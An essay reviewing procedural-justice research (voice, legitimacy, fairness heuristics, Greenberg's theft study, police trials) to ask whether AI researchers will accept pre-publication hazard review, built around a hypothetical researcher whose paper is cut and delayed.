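# Procedural justice and whether researchers accept AI hazard review as legitimate

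## What hazard review is and what it means to accept it

Hazard review is a check, before publication or release, of whether research could help someone cause serious harm. Reviewers can clear the work, edit it, delay it or withhold it. Biologists know it as a response to dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but could also be used to do serious harm. The official American definition of the most worrying kind covers only the life sciences. The National Academies quote it from a 2024 policy, which an executive order rescinded in May 2025. Some AI organisations now run similar checks on their own papers and code. Leading AI companies also restrict access to their most capable models for the same reason, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of a TIME article.

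Hazard review depends heavily on the researchers whose work is reviewed, because they know what they have found and the reviewers at first do not. Whether researchers disclose awkward details and abide by an unwelcome decision may depend on procedural justice, which is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from its result.

### A paper goes to review

In a hypothetical case, Ines, a researcher at an AI company, has found that two days of cheap extra training enable a freely downloadable language model to break into the control software of water-treatment plants without human help. Her paper contains the result, the training recipe and a section on how plant operators could detect the attack. The deadline for a conference is three weeks away, and company rules require every paper to go through hazard review before submission.

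*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a hazard review form that the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research institute, developed for its own biosecurity projects. The lead researcher completes a short first part while drafting the proposal, usually in under half an hour. A second part, with 16 questions, follows early in the project and takes about an hour. Before publication, the researcher answers both parts again. The first question is whether the project is likely to generate hazardous information. If the researcher answers "no", the questions about who might misuse the information, and how badly, no longer apply.

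The next step is triage, which separates routine papers from worrying ones. In the Meselson design, this depends largely on the researcher's own first answer. Institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on human participants before it starts, sort studies differently. Under the American rules in the Federal Register (2024), some categories of study are exempt, and a single experienced member may approve others that carry minimal risk, but only the board may refuse a study. Suppose Ines's company has copied this arrangement, and the sorting officer passes her paper up to a panel.

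The panel must now judge how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. Atanda and colleagues have researchers score both from 1 to 5 and place the result on a grid. A likelihood of 3 with a consequence of 2 leads to a recommendation to publish without the methods or the sensitive data. Worse scores lead to sharing only on a need-to-know basis, or to not doing the research. The grid's designers concede that it is cruder than it looks. It can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of the same disaster in one box, though the expected harm differs a hundredfold. The organisation's leaders therefore treat the score as one of several considerations, and may call in a board of experts.

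Expert reviewers also disagree about risk. In an account published by the National Academies, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA-synthesis company, described the review of a report that his company had drafted with Microsoft. He said the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The least tolerant reviewers could have outsized influence, he said, because authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

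Then the panel notifies Ines. US federal regulations (eCFR) require an IRB that refuses a study to give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond in person or in writing. Ines's panel has no such obligation. It may also have good reason to say little, since a memo identifying exactly which paragraph is dangerous would itself be dangerous.

Finally, she may appeal. At Brigham Young University, an appeal against a refusal goes back to the full board, and the BYU IRB procedures don't allow the institution to override the outcome. The Meselson framework encourages feedback from researchers but sets out no separate appeal process, and the centre's leaders make the final decision. At Ines's company, the appeal goes to the research director, who is also responsible for product launches.

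Suppose the panel clears Ines's result but cuts the recipe and holds the paper for six months, so she misses the conference. Ines argues that this is a mistake because plant operators cannot test their defences without the recipe.

### Five responses

Ines may comply willingly, cutting the recipe and waiting because she accepts the panel's authority to decide, even though she still believes it decided badly. A researcher who obeys only decisions she would have made anyway has not accepted an authority. She may comply grudgingly, doing what the letter requires because she fears for her job, and volunteering nothing further. She may challenge the decision openly, through the appeal or in public under her own name. She may evade the review, avoiding or misleading it while appearing to respect it, for example by describing the work next time as "robustness testing in industrial settings" or by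 letting a co-author at a university quietly post the recipe. Or she may leave for an employer with no such panel, or switch to a harmless subject.

An outsider would struggle to tell willing compliance, grudging compliance and successful evasion apart. A company that counts only submitted forms and obeyed decisions could therefore consider its review a success even if researchers routinely withheld information.

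Open challenge is visible, and there is some reason to think it differs from evasion in kind, not just degree. Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, studied people's encounters with regulators and distinguished resistant defiance, roughly a grievance against an authority that ought to do better, from dismissive defiance, in which people treat the authority as irrelevant or as an opponent to outwit. Fair procedure reduced resistant defiance over time but not dismissive defiance, though it was associated with better self-reported compliance among people high in either. If the pattern holds for researchers, a company that treats appeals as disloyalty is punishing the people whose attitude it could most easily change.

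Even a company that only wants to keep the recipe out of the paper should care which kind of compliance it gets, because the panel can cut only what it knows about. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, and that chance may be very small when the author is the main source of information about the hazard. The Institute of Medicine's *Responsible Research* (2003) raised a related worry about IRBs, which is that sometimes the only person available to answer a board's technical questions is the investigator who submitted the study and has a stake in the outcome. The report recommended independent scientific review, but that helps less when a finding is so new that only its authors understand it.

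Requiring researchers to register their plans would help somewhat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes this for high-risk AI work, on the ground that a forbidden project could then go ahead only if the authorities misclassified it or someone flagrantly circumvented the rules. Registration would expose a project that Ines never registered, but it would do much less about one she registered with a bland description.

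Authors often don't discuss the risks of their work when nobody requires them to. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that attack computer systems on their own, a field with obvious potential for misuse. Only 57% of the papers acknowledged that potential, and 15% reported countermeasures. These figures come from published papers, not answers to a reviewer's form, and some authors surely saw risks they did not write about. But a panel that relies on authors to raise concerns depends on their willingness to volunteer such risks.

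If Ines complies grudgingly, she will answer the questions on the form truthfully but won't mention a second dataset, which nobody asked about, that makes the attack even easier. She would mention it to people whose judgement she respected, so the panel needs her willing compliance, at least when she submits her work. If she discloses everything and then appeals the decision, she has done the review no harm and may have corrected an error.

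Conscience may lead researchers to disclose hazards even if they have no regard for the panel. *Obeying the Law in America* names legitimacy and morality as the two main ethical motives for everyday obedience to law, and puts both ahead of fear of punishment. Ines might disclose everything simply because she dreads a poisoned water supply. But conscience is not enough, because she would be acting on her own estimate of the danger, and the panel exists for the cases in which that estimate is wrong.

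### Believing in an authority and being right to

"Legitimacy" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Perceived legitimacy, which is what psychologists measure, is people's belief that an authority over them has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes it as a property that leads people to feel they ought to defer to decisions, and so to follow them voluntarily. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that an order based on such belief was more stable than one based on self-interest or habit. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority actually has the right to decide, whatever anyone believes.

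The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a test for the second from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. Ines already has a reason not to help people poison a city. On Raz's test, the panel has authority over her paper if she would serve that reason better by deferring to the panel than by deciding alone.

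Researchers can believe the panel has a right to their deference when it does not. Suppose it answers within days, hears Ines out and explains its decisions kindly, but holds back papers mainly when they would make a product about to launch look bad. The researchers don't know this and trust the panel. Their deference does nothing to make water plants safer, so the panel fails Raz's test. It also fails a more sociological test from David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. He held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and not merely because they believe in it. Ines and her colleagues believe that hazard reviewers should judge hazards, so the panel could not justify its practice to them on those terms.

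Reviewers can also have the right without researchers believing that they do. For example, independent security experts might have a proper mandate and judge danger far better than authors do, but send one-line refusals because any explanation would point attackers to the flaw. Researchers may well conclude that the experts are guessing or hiding something.

How candid researchers are with a hazard review panel depends on whether they believe it is legitimate, so a company could use research on perceived legitimacy to make a bad panel popular. Evidence that a courteous hearing makes people more willing to comply does not show that they ought to comply.

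### Why so much of the evidence concerns IRBs

Little has been written about hazard review in AI because it is so new and private, but there is a large literature on institutional review boards (IRBs). IRBs owe their legal footing in the United States to public anger over the Tuskegee study, in which researchers told Black men, most of them poor, that they were being treated for "bad blood" while observing the course of their untreated syphilis, even after penicillin proved a cure. According to *Regulating Human Research*, by the sociologist Babb, Congress responded in 1974 with the National Research Act, which led to the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles, and to rules requiring IRBs to review federally funded research on human subjects. A board has at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and may approve a study, require changes or refuse it. Babb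 counts more than ten thousand boards under a federal office of 22 employees. No other body has held this sort of power over so many researchers for so long, and many of those researchers study attitudes and institutions professionally. In AI policy, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites IRBs as an existing, though slow, model for reviewing research plans.

Until the late 1990s, institutional review boards (IRBs) were mostly committees of faculty volunteers with a little clerical help. Babb shows that paid compliance staff took over many of the decisions after a round of scandals and federal enforcement. A researcher who complains about "the IRB" may therefore be objecting to colleagues' ethical judgement or to an office's handling of paperwork, and these would call for different remedies.

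Hazard review is less like IRB review than it first appears. An IRB protects identifiable participants, whom the researcher can usually ask for consent. Hazard reviewers protect strangers, such as the customers of a water plant that someone may attack years later. Under American regulations, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which are the effects a hazard reviewer has to consider. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, from a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that boards also minimise risks to living people who are exposed to the research without being its subjects. This description fits a participant's family better than the water plant's customers.

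The timing also differs. An IRB decides before a study starts, so a refused investigator loses a plan, whereas hazard reviewers usually decide when the work is done, and a refusal may deprive Ines of a year's results and the credit for being first. Earlier review is possible, and the Meselson Center attempts it, but its second form comes only once a project is under way because the hazard is sometimes hard to see at the outset. Researchers would probably resent the later decision more, in which case findings about IRBs understate how hard it is to get researchers to accept hazard review. But preventing a poisoned water supply is a stronger reason to interfere than correcting the wording of a consent form, so AI researchers may tolerate more interference. Research on IRBs can't establish which effect is larger.

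Hazard reviewers also have a stronger motive than an IRB to refuse when in doubt, because an IRB can suspend a study that turns out to be harming people, whereas nobody can recall a published recipe. Under the regulations in the eCFR, an institution's officials may not approve a study that the IRB has refused, though they may block one it has approved. The research director, however, can overrule Ines's panel in either direction, and Ines's colleagues know this.

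## Theories of why people accept decisions they dislike

Ines has lost her recipe and her conference, and she thinks the panel was wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked why people in her position so often accept the decision. They have mostly studied litigants, employees and people stopped by the police, so applying their theories to Ines is an extrapolation.

### Voice as indirect control

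The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker opened the field with *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished decision control, the power to settle the outcome of a dispute, from process control, the power to choose and present the evidence used to settle it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, classifies procedures by who holds each kind of control. People who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but still decide the outcome. In an adversarial trial the parties present the evidence and a judge decides, while in an inquisitorial trial the judge controls both. When Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students without using words like "judge" and "lawyer", a strong majority chose the adversarial one as the fairest.

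They argued that voice, the chance to put one's case, is the next best thing to deciding, because someone who can't make the decision can still influence it. A person who loses after a proper hearing can also expect to win other cases later. Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues describe this as enlightened self-interest in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice* (2001). On this theory, Ines will accept the loss of her recipe if she could argue for it before the panel decided and if she thinks such arguments sometimes succeed. A hearing after the decision should not make her more willing to accept the loss.

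The evidence is divided. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having voice makes people think they will get what they want, as the theory requires. But people in experiments also rate a procedure as fairer when they are allowed to comment on a decision that is already final. And MacCoun reports that employees who had lost their jobs remained better colleagues until they left if managers had handled the layoff decently, even though these employees had few future decisions to benefit from.

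People will also put up with long delays to get a hearing. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending smaller car-accident claims to informal arbitration. Cases took longer because litigants who would once have settled privately now wanted to be heard. The share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, the litigants rated telling their side as more important than winning or saving money. A company that introduces proper hearings can therefore expect more authors to contest its decisions, at least at first.

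Thibaut and Walker recommended adversarial hearings for some disputes, but not for scientific questions. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that in 1978 they distinguished conflicts of interest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, from "cognitive conflicts", where everyone gains from the right answer. Scientific questions were their model of a cognitive conflict, and they wanted a neutral investigator to control the evidence in such conflicts. In an experiment that Walker and Thibaut ran with a colleague, participants acting for a client gave the court almost none of the unfavourable facts they had found, while neutral investigators passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly the same proportion.

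Ines's dispute involves both a question of fact and a conflict of interest. She and the panel should both want to know whether an amateur could use the recipe, but interests conflict over whether she should miss a conference to spare strangers a risk. Thibaut and Walker proposed two stages for mixed disputes, so a neutral tester might try the recipe first, and Ines would then argue about the cuts and the delay. Sevier's experiments suggest that people see a tribunal as more legitimate when its procedure suits the kind of dispute. MacCoun doubts that the distinction between factual disputes and conflicts of interest holds up in practice. In hazard review, the two-stage scheme also takes control of the evidence away from Ines at the stage where she knows most, and an investigator can't test a dataset she hasn't mentioned.

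### Leventhal's six criteria

People look for more in a procedure than influence over the result. In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for judging procedures. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) lists them as consistency, freedom from self-interest or bias, accuracy, correctability, representation of everyone concerned, and ethicality.

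In hazard review, consistency would mean that the panel cuts a dangerous recipe from a famous team's paper as readily as from an intern's. Freedom from bias rules out reviewers who gain when a paper is withheld, such as the manager of a product that the paper makes look bad. Accuracy would require someone to check that the recipe works before the panel scores the danger. Correctability calls for an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and for a way to release the recipe once a software fix has made it harmless. Representation means that the panel hears from Ines and also from plant operators, who bear the risk whichever way it decides. Ethicality would bar the panel from, for example, searching researchers' private messages for undeclared hazards or handing an unpublished technique to a rival team.

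Ines's company does badly here because she can appeal only to a research director with a stake in the answer. But even a well-meaning company would have trouble meeting all six criteria at once. Consulting plant operators improves representation but also spreads the recipe to more people. Applying a fixed rule to every paper is consistent but may be inaccurate for an attack that nobody foresaw when the company wrote it.

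Leventhal's list describes what people count as fair but doesn't explain why fairness would make them obey. It predicts only that Ines will object less if she thinks the panel has met more of the criteria.

Later researchers added interactional justice, the fairness of personal treatment. In *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt divides it into interpersonal justice (respect) and informational justice (honest and adequate explanation). The division is useful for hazard review because secrecy limits only what a panel can explain. A panel that can't tell Ines which paragraph is dangerous can still answer her promptly, address her as a colleague and admit that it is withholding something.

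### Standing in the group, and legitimacy

Indirect control does not easily explain why politeness matters, since politeness doesn't change verdicts. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in 1988, the group-value model, which they later extended into a relational model of authority. People depend on groups that could neglect or exclude them, and they treat an authority's conduct as evidence of their standing in the group. They notice whether the authority is neutral, whether they can trust its motives, and whether it treats them with the respect due to a full member. Ines would learn nothing about her recipe from a one-line refusal, but she might conclude from it that the company sees her as a hazard to be managed.

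If this is right, process should matter most to people who care about belonging to the group. Studies have found this pattern, and Cropanzano and colleagues consider them probably the best evidence for the model. MacCoun describes a survey of union members in which those who thought a procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept their supervisors' decisions. The exceptions were members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. Ines may think of herself mainly as an employee of the company or as a member of a security research community that publishes its findings. In the second case, courtesy from a company panel should matter much less to her, and she might take a refusal better from respected people in her own field.

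Fair treatment can also make a refusal hurt more. Cropanzano and colleagues describe an experiment in which applicants rejected for a job through an unfair process could blame the process, and were afterwards more confident in their abilities than applicants rejected through a fair one. This may not carry over to hazard review, where a refusal doesn't imply that the research is poor, since a recipe that alarms the panel probably works.

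Tyler added legitimacy as a middle step. In his model, fair procedures lead people to believe that an authority has the right to decide, and this belief leads them to accept its decisions. If Ines came to believe this about the panel, her acceptance would extend beyond the paper in dispute, and she would be more candid on the next form, even where nobody could catch an omission.

Tyler tested the idea by interviewing people in Chicago twice. Their opinion of the police and courts at the first interview predicted their later obedience to the law better than their early obedience predicted their later opinion. The political scientist James Gibson nevertheless argued that Tyler had the order backwards, and that people who already consider an authority legitimate judge its procedures kindly. In American survey data from 1987, Gibson found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy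 and one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that this is what the model implies. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be the product of the other two:

0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06

The arithmetic is correct, but it can't settle the dispute, because the same product follows if legitimacy comes first and causes both the good opinion of the procedure and the acceptance. MacCoun thinks Tyler's later evidence supports Tyler's reading, and that causation almost surely runs both ways. If it does run both ways, researchers will give a panel they already distrust less credit for a careful hearing than they would give a panel they trust.

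Accepting a decision is also different from complying with it. Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. On a standardised scale, trust in the authority (0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) predicted acceptance far better than the fairness of the outcome did (0.09). The same three factors predicted compliance only weakly (0.12, 0.06 and 0.07). Tyler and Huo attributed this to fear of punishment, which they said can produce compliance without acceptance. Fear could make Ines delete the recipe, but it is less likely to make her mention the second dataset, so candour may be more closely tied to acceptance than ordinary compliance is. However, nobody in these surveys was deciding what to disclose, and the weak results for compliance are a reason not to infer conduct from attitudes.

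### Judging an authority one cannot check

Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos developed fairness heuristic theory from a problem that everyone who joins an organisation faces. Members can achieve things they could not achieve alone, but only by giving other people power to exploit them, and they rarely have enough information to tell whether those people deserve their trust. According to Cropanzano and colleagues, people therefore use a shortcut, or heuristic. They quickly judge how fairly the authority treats them, rely on that judgement in place of direct evidence of trustworthiness, and use it to interpret later events.

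The theory suits hazard review unusually well because Ines has little to go on except how the reviewers behaved. She doesn't know what the panel knows about attackers, or how it dealt with other papers. She can't learn from the results either, because if nobody poisons a reservoir, the panel may have prevented an attack or there may never have been a danger.

If a researcher judges reviewers by their manner because she has little else to judge them by, their manner should matter less to her once she has better evidence. MacCoun reports experiments in which people cared less about having a chance to give their views if they already knew whether an authority was trustworthy, or knew what outcomes others had received. A company could provide such evidence by publishing how many papers its panel had cleared, cut and delayed, and how long each decision took.

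First encounters should also count for more than later ones. Lind, Kray and Thompson (2001), in *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments*, found this effect only among participants they had led to identify with their work group. Because people build the impression from whatever information they have, a grievance about something else, such as a promotion, may affect how Ines sees the panel. Qin and Zhang (2022), in *Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance*, surveyed 264 employees of three Chinese manufacturers and found that those with a general sense of injustice reported more deliberate violations of company norms. The association was stronger among people who readily excused their own harmful acts. Such a survey can't rule out that rule-breakers come to see their employer as unjust because it suits them.

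### Explanations that don't depend on fair process

Perhaps researchers only weigh what they stand to gain and lose. If a pure deterrence theory is right, Ines cuts the recipe because the panel will read the final version, keeps quiet about the dataset because nobody will find it, and would do both however the reviewers treated her. MacCoun notes that the correlation between legal penalties and obedience to the law is surprisingly weak, and partly spurious. But the police can't watch most citizens most of the time, whereas an AI company can see what its staff upload and can dismiss them. Deterrence may work better in an AI company, at least for actions that leave a record.

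Another possible explanation is that people simply like decisions that favour them. MacCoun cites contrary evidence from a study of litigants in nine American states who could accept an arbitrator's award or go on to trial. Their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). He also warns against such comparisons, because the result depends partly on how well the researchers measured each factor and how much it varied among the people they studied.

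Across 45 samples, Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that fair process mattered most when the result was bad, and that the result mattered most when the process was unfair. One sample, which comes close to Ines's situation, consisted of 106 authors who had received either a rejection or an invitation to revise from the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. A good explanation did more to make the decision seem fair to the rejected authors than to those invited to revise. A hazard panel that clears nearly everything could therefore be careless for years and draw few complaints until it refuses a paper.

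Researchers may also comply because they agree with a rule's purpose, and rebel when they think a decision defeats that purpose. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls such convictions moral mandates. In one study MacCoun reviews, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a guilty verdict was unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. Ines may feel the same way if she is convinced that withholding the recipe leaves water plants undefended. MacCoun is puzzled about where the effect stops, since litigants surely have strong convictions about their own cases and still respond to fair treatment.

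If moral mandates are common among researchers, the content of the rules deserves attention before the conduct of hearings. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012) argues similarly that a criminal justice system benefits from being seen as both procedurally fair and morally credible, but should put moral credibility first in the uncommon cases where it can effectively pursue only one. For hazard review, this would mean abolishing rules that researchers consider senseless before training reviewers to be polite. Critics of ethics boards have also argued that courteous enforcement does not repair a defective rule.

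Finally, Ines might defer because she thinks the reviewers know more than she does. If she is right, this would be close to the reason for deference that Raz's test requires. The reviewers' manners might also matter less to her. MacCoun describes a study of recorded medical appointments in which primary care physicians who had never been sued by a patient explained more, joked more and did more to encourage patients to talk than those who had been sued. The researchers found no such difference among surgeons. Patients may judge surgeons by their skill, although the study did not establish this.

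Expertise has limits as a basis for authority, as the American "science court" proposal of the 1960s and 1970s illustrates. Its supporters wanted qualified experts to settle the factual questions behind public policy. Sevier recounts that President Ford's administration took up the proposal and held a public hearing in 1976, where critics doubted that anyone could separate the scientific facts from the moral questions. The plan lapsed under the next president. Ines could likewise accept that a security expert knows whether her recipe works but deny that the expert has any special knowledge of how much risk justifies a six-month delay.

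### MacCoun's warning

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because the desire for voice and dignity that helps people cooperate also makes them easy to manipulate. He describes a judge's settlement conference that produced terms acceptable to the lawyers on both sides. The plaintiff was absent, and her lawyer feared she would refuse the terms because she wanted a proper hearing. The judge put on a robe, brought her into an otherwise empty courtroom and let her speak from the witness stand. After giving her account, she agreed to the settlement. MacCoun also reports that an insurance executive asked him and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

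A hazard panel could do this to Ines without being cynical. Its members might decide on Monday, hear her sympathetically on Wednesday and send a considerate letter on Friday, believing they had been fair. If they were wrong about the recipe, plant operators would go without it, and the one person who understood the mistake would have stopped objecting. Fair process is more dangerous here than in a lawsuit over money because the people harmed by the mistake don't know the paper exists and can't complain themselves.

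Tyler has said that his model does not address whether people ought to defer. MacCoun thinks researchers can make progress on that question by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how the authority actually reaches its decisions. A company could record the review panel's provisional decision before each hearing and count how often the hearing changed it. If no hearing ever changed a decision, either the panel was remarkably good or the hearings were for show. Outside experts could review a sample of papers to find out which.

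The theories are easiest to tell apart when a panel's courtesy doesn't match the quality of its judgement. In both cases below, the panel cuts the recipe and delays the paper, and Ines initially disagrees. In the courteous case, the panel hears her out and explains its decision, but the recipe was safe to publish and plant operators needed it. In the brusque case, the panel sends a one-line refusal without a hearing, but the recipe would have enabled attacks.

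| Theory | Courteous but wrong | Brusque but right |
|---|---|---|
| Thibaut and Walker's indirect control | Ines accepts the decision if she thinks her arguments could have changed it. | She resists, because she had no influence. |
| Leventhal's criteria | She is inclined to accept, but less so once she notices the inaccuracy, and she looks for a way to correct it. | She gives some credit for accuracy if she can see it, and objects to the lack of representation. |
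| Lind and Tyler's group-value model | She accepts if she identifies with the company. Otherwise the courtesy has little effect. | She feels slighted if she identifies with the company. Otherwise the rudeness has little effect. |
| Tyler's legitimacy model | She defers, and is candid in later reviews too. | She may obey, but becomes less candid over time. |
| Fairness heuristic theory | She trusts the panel until she gets firm evidence of its error. | She distrusts the panel unless she already knows that it is reliable. |
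| Deterrence | She complies where the panel can check and withholds what it can't. | She does the same. |
| Satisfaction with the result | She resents losing the recipe and the conference. | She resents it just as much. |
| Agreement with the rule's purpose | She resists, because she thinks the cut protects nobody. | She complies if she comes to see the danger. |
| Trust in expertise | She complies for as long as she thinks the reviewers know better. | She complies if she has reason to think them competent. |

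## Experiments on voice, explanation and respect

Surveys can't easily distinguish these theories, because a researcher who already respects a panel may remember its conduct as fair. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding who gets a hearing or a proper explanation. Most then measure attitudes, such as how fair a decision seemed or whether people say they would obey. Far fewer measure behaviour, which should matter most to a panel that needs Ines to mention her second dataset.

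### Speaking before and after the decision

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether voice makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't affect the result. Undergraduates worked on a scheduling task for which the experimenter set a target. Some gave their views before the experimenter set the target, some only after hearing that it was final, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control over the target accounted for some, but not all, of the benefit of voice.

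These were ratings of fairness, and the students who spoke late knew that the target was final. The result therefore gives some support to a frank meeting where the panel tells Ines that it has decided and asks what she thinks, but not to a sham hearing, which works only until she learns that the panel had already decided.

People may also value a chance to speak even if they don't take it. In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that having the opportunity to speak predicted fairness ratings, but speaking did not. Students were more likely to speak if they thought it would do some good. A company shouldn't abolish its appeal process just because few authors use it, or assume that authors who don't appeal are content, since they may not bother if they expect to lose.

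In experiments in the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues found that people who had their say, and then learned that a peer also thought the result unfair, could end up less satisfied than people who had no say. They called this the frustration effect. Some other evidence against voice is weaker than it looked. Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996), in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, attributed part of it to a confounded design, one that changes something else along with the factor under study, and ran three new studies to correct the problem. Still, the conditions for the frustration effect are easy to meet in a research group. If three colleagues tell Ines that the cut is absurd, she may come to see her hearing as a charade.

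How the listener behaves may matter a lot. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review includes an experiment in which 109 middle and senior managers, in 20 existing teams, worked on a business strategy. The experiment varied whether the leader's decision reflected the members' preferences and whether the leader showed attention to their views, for example by taking notes and rephrasing what they said. Attention had a larger effect on the members' attitudes, including commitment to the decision and trust in the leader, when the leader decided against the team. A hazard panel could show similar attention with little effort by opening its reply to Ines with an accurate statement of her argument that plant operators need the recipe.

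### Pay cuts and theft

The best-known evidence on behaviour is *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), a study of three plants belonging to one American manufacturer. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants to avoid layoffs. Greenberg chose at random which of the two would get a thorough explanation. At that plant, the company president met the workers for about 90 minutes, showed them charts of cash flow, repeatedly expressed regret and spent about an hour on questions. At the other, a vice president met the workers for about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, expressed no regret and offered to answer one or two questions before catching a plane. The third plant kept its normal pay.

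The company estimated theft each week from the share of its tools and supplies that had disappeared for no known reason. The people who counted the stock did not know what Greenberg expected to find. During the cut, losses averaged 3.7% at the plant on normal pay, 5.7% at the plant with the thorough explanation and 8.9% at the plant with the brief one. If losses would otherwise have stayed at 3.7% at all three plants, the cut added 2.0 percentage points where the president explained it thoroughly and 5.2 where the vice president explained it briefly. Losses did not differ significantly among the three plants before or after the cut. Twelve of the 52 workers still at the plant with the brief explanation resigned during the cut, compared with one at the other two plants combined.

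Greenberg also asked workers every two weeks how fair they thought their pay was. Scores could range from 20 to 90. The averages at the two plants with pay cuts were as follows:

| Explanation | Before the cut, on full pay | During the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough and apologetic | 61.22 | 59.56 |
| Brief and unapologetic | 56.87 | 40.20 |

The gap between the plants grew from 4.35 points to 19.36, an interaction (a difference between differences) of 15.01 points. This fits the pattern Brockner and Wiesenfeld found, in which process mattered most when the result was bad. The table is an imperfect example because neither plant had heard its explanation before the pay cut, so the scores on full pay can't show what a good explanation adds to a good result.

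At the plant with the thorough explanation, workers felt almost as fairly paid as before, but theft still rose by a statistically significant amount. The president would have concluded from the questionnaires alone that the meeting had solved the problem. An AI company could make the same mistake if it surveyed its researchers, found that they considered the panel fair, and inferred that they were telling the panel everything.

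The study has serious weaknesses. It randomly assigned the two explanations to two whole plants, so an unrelated difference between the plants, such as their norms about stealing, could have produced the result. At the plant with the brief explanation, 30 of the original 53 workers provided complete questionnaires, compared with 55 of 64 at the other. The published table also seems to contain a misprint. It shows that workers understood the basis of their pay best at the plant with the brief explanation, while the text reports the opposite.

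The two meetings also differed in length, information, remorse and the rank of the speaker, and Greenberg could not tell which of these differences mattered. Ines's panel needs to know, because it can express regret but may not be able to share the equivalent of the president's charts.

In a 1993 laboratory experiment described by Brockner and Wiesenfeld, Greenberg separated the effects of information and sensitivity. He paid 102 undergraduates either fairly or too little for clerical work. He separately varied whether he had a valid basis for setting the pay and how sensitively the experimenter treated them, then measured how much money they took that wasn't theirs. Each factor interacted with pay, and students stole most when low pay came with unfair treatment. This suggests that a panel that can't tell Ines which paragraph alarmed it could still reduce evasion by refusing her considerately.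 However, taking money from a stranger once is very different from deciding year after year what to tell an employer.

### Why process matters more when the result is bad

To explain the interaction, Folger proposed that people resent a bad result when they can easily imagine a better one and see no good reason why they didn't get it. He called this referent cognitions theory. In one of his experiments, 60 female students did badly at a task after the experimenter changed the rules. Half believed they would have done better under the old rules, and half thought the change had made no difference. Some in each group heard a good reason for the change. Hearing it reduced anger and resentment more among students who thought they would have done better under the old rules. The same interaction didn't appear in how dissatisfied or upset the students said they were.

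Ines would be in a similar position if the company tightened its policy while she was writing, especially if a colleague had published a comparable recipe the year before. A panel that expects such comparisons could explain what had changed since the earlier paper, for example that models can now use a recipe without human help.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld point out that the indirect-control and group-value theories could explain the interaction too, since a bad result gives people reason to worry about future results and about their standing. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If Ines mainly wants better results later, the panel should show her how often authors win. If she is worried about her standing, a visit from a senior reviewer might help more.

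A smoking ban is a closer parallel to hazard review than a pay cut, since both restrict some people to protect others. When a financial services company banned smoking at work, Greenberg studied how 732 clerical employees reacted to announcements that differed in how informative and how sensitive they were. Both features affected acceptance more among heavier smokers, who had more to lose. He measured acceptance by employees' commitment to the company, their intention to stay and how fair they thought the ban was, not by whether they complied with it.

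Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured such different things. Their review therefore shows that the interaction is common but not how large it is. Many of the field studies were surveys in which nobody varied the process. Some other studies found no interaction or the reverse. The reverse was most common when people judged themselves, as with the rejected job applicants who could blame an unfair process.

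### Trials with the police

Police officers have much more power over the people they stop than experimenters have over students. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia, either to normal practice or to a script based on procedural justice (*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, 2012). An ordinary stop lasted about 20 seconds and consisted of little more than instructions for blowing into the device, according to *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues. Officers using the script also explained the purpose of the test, talked about traffic deaths, invited questions and thanked the driver for something, such as wearing a seat belt.

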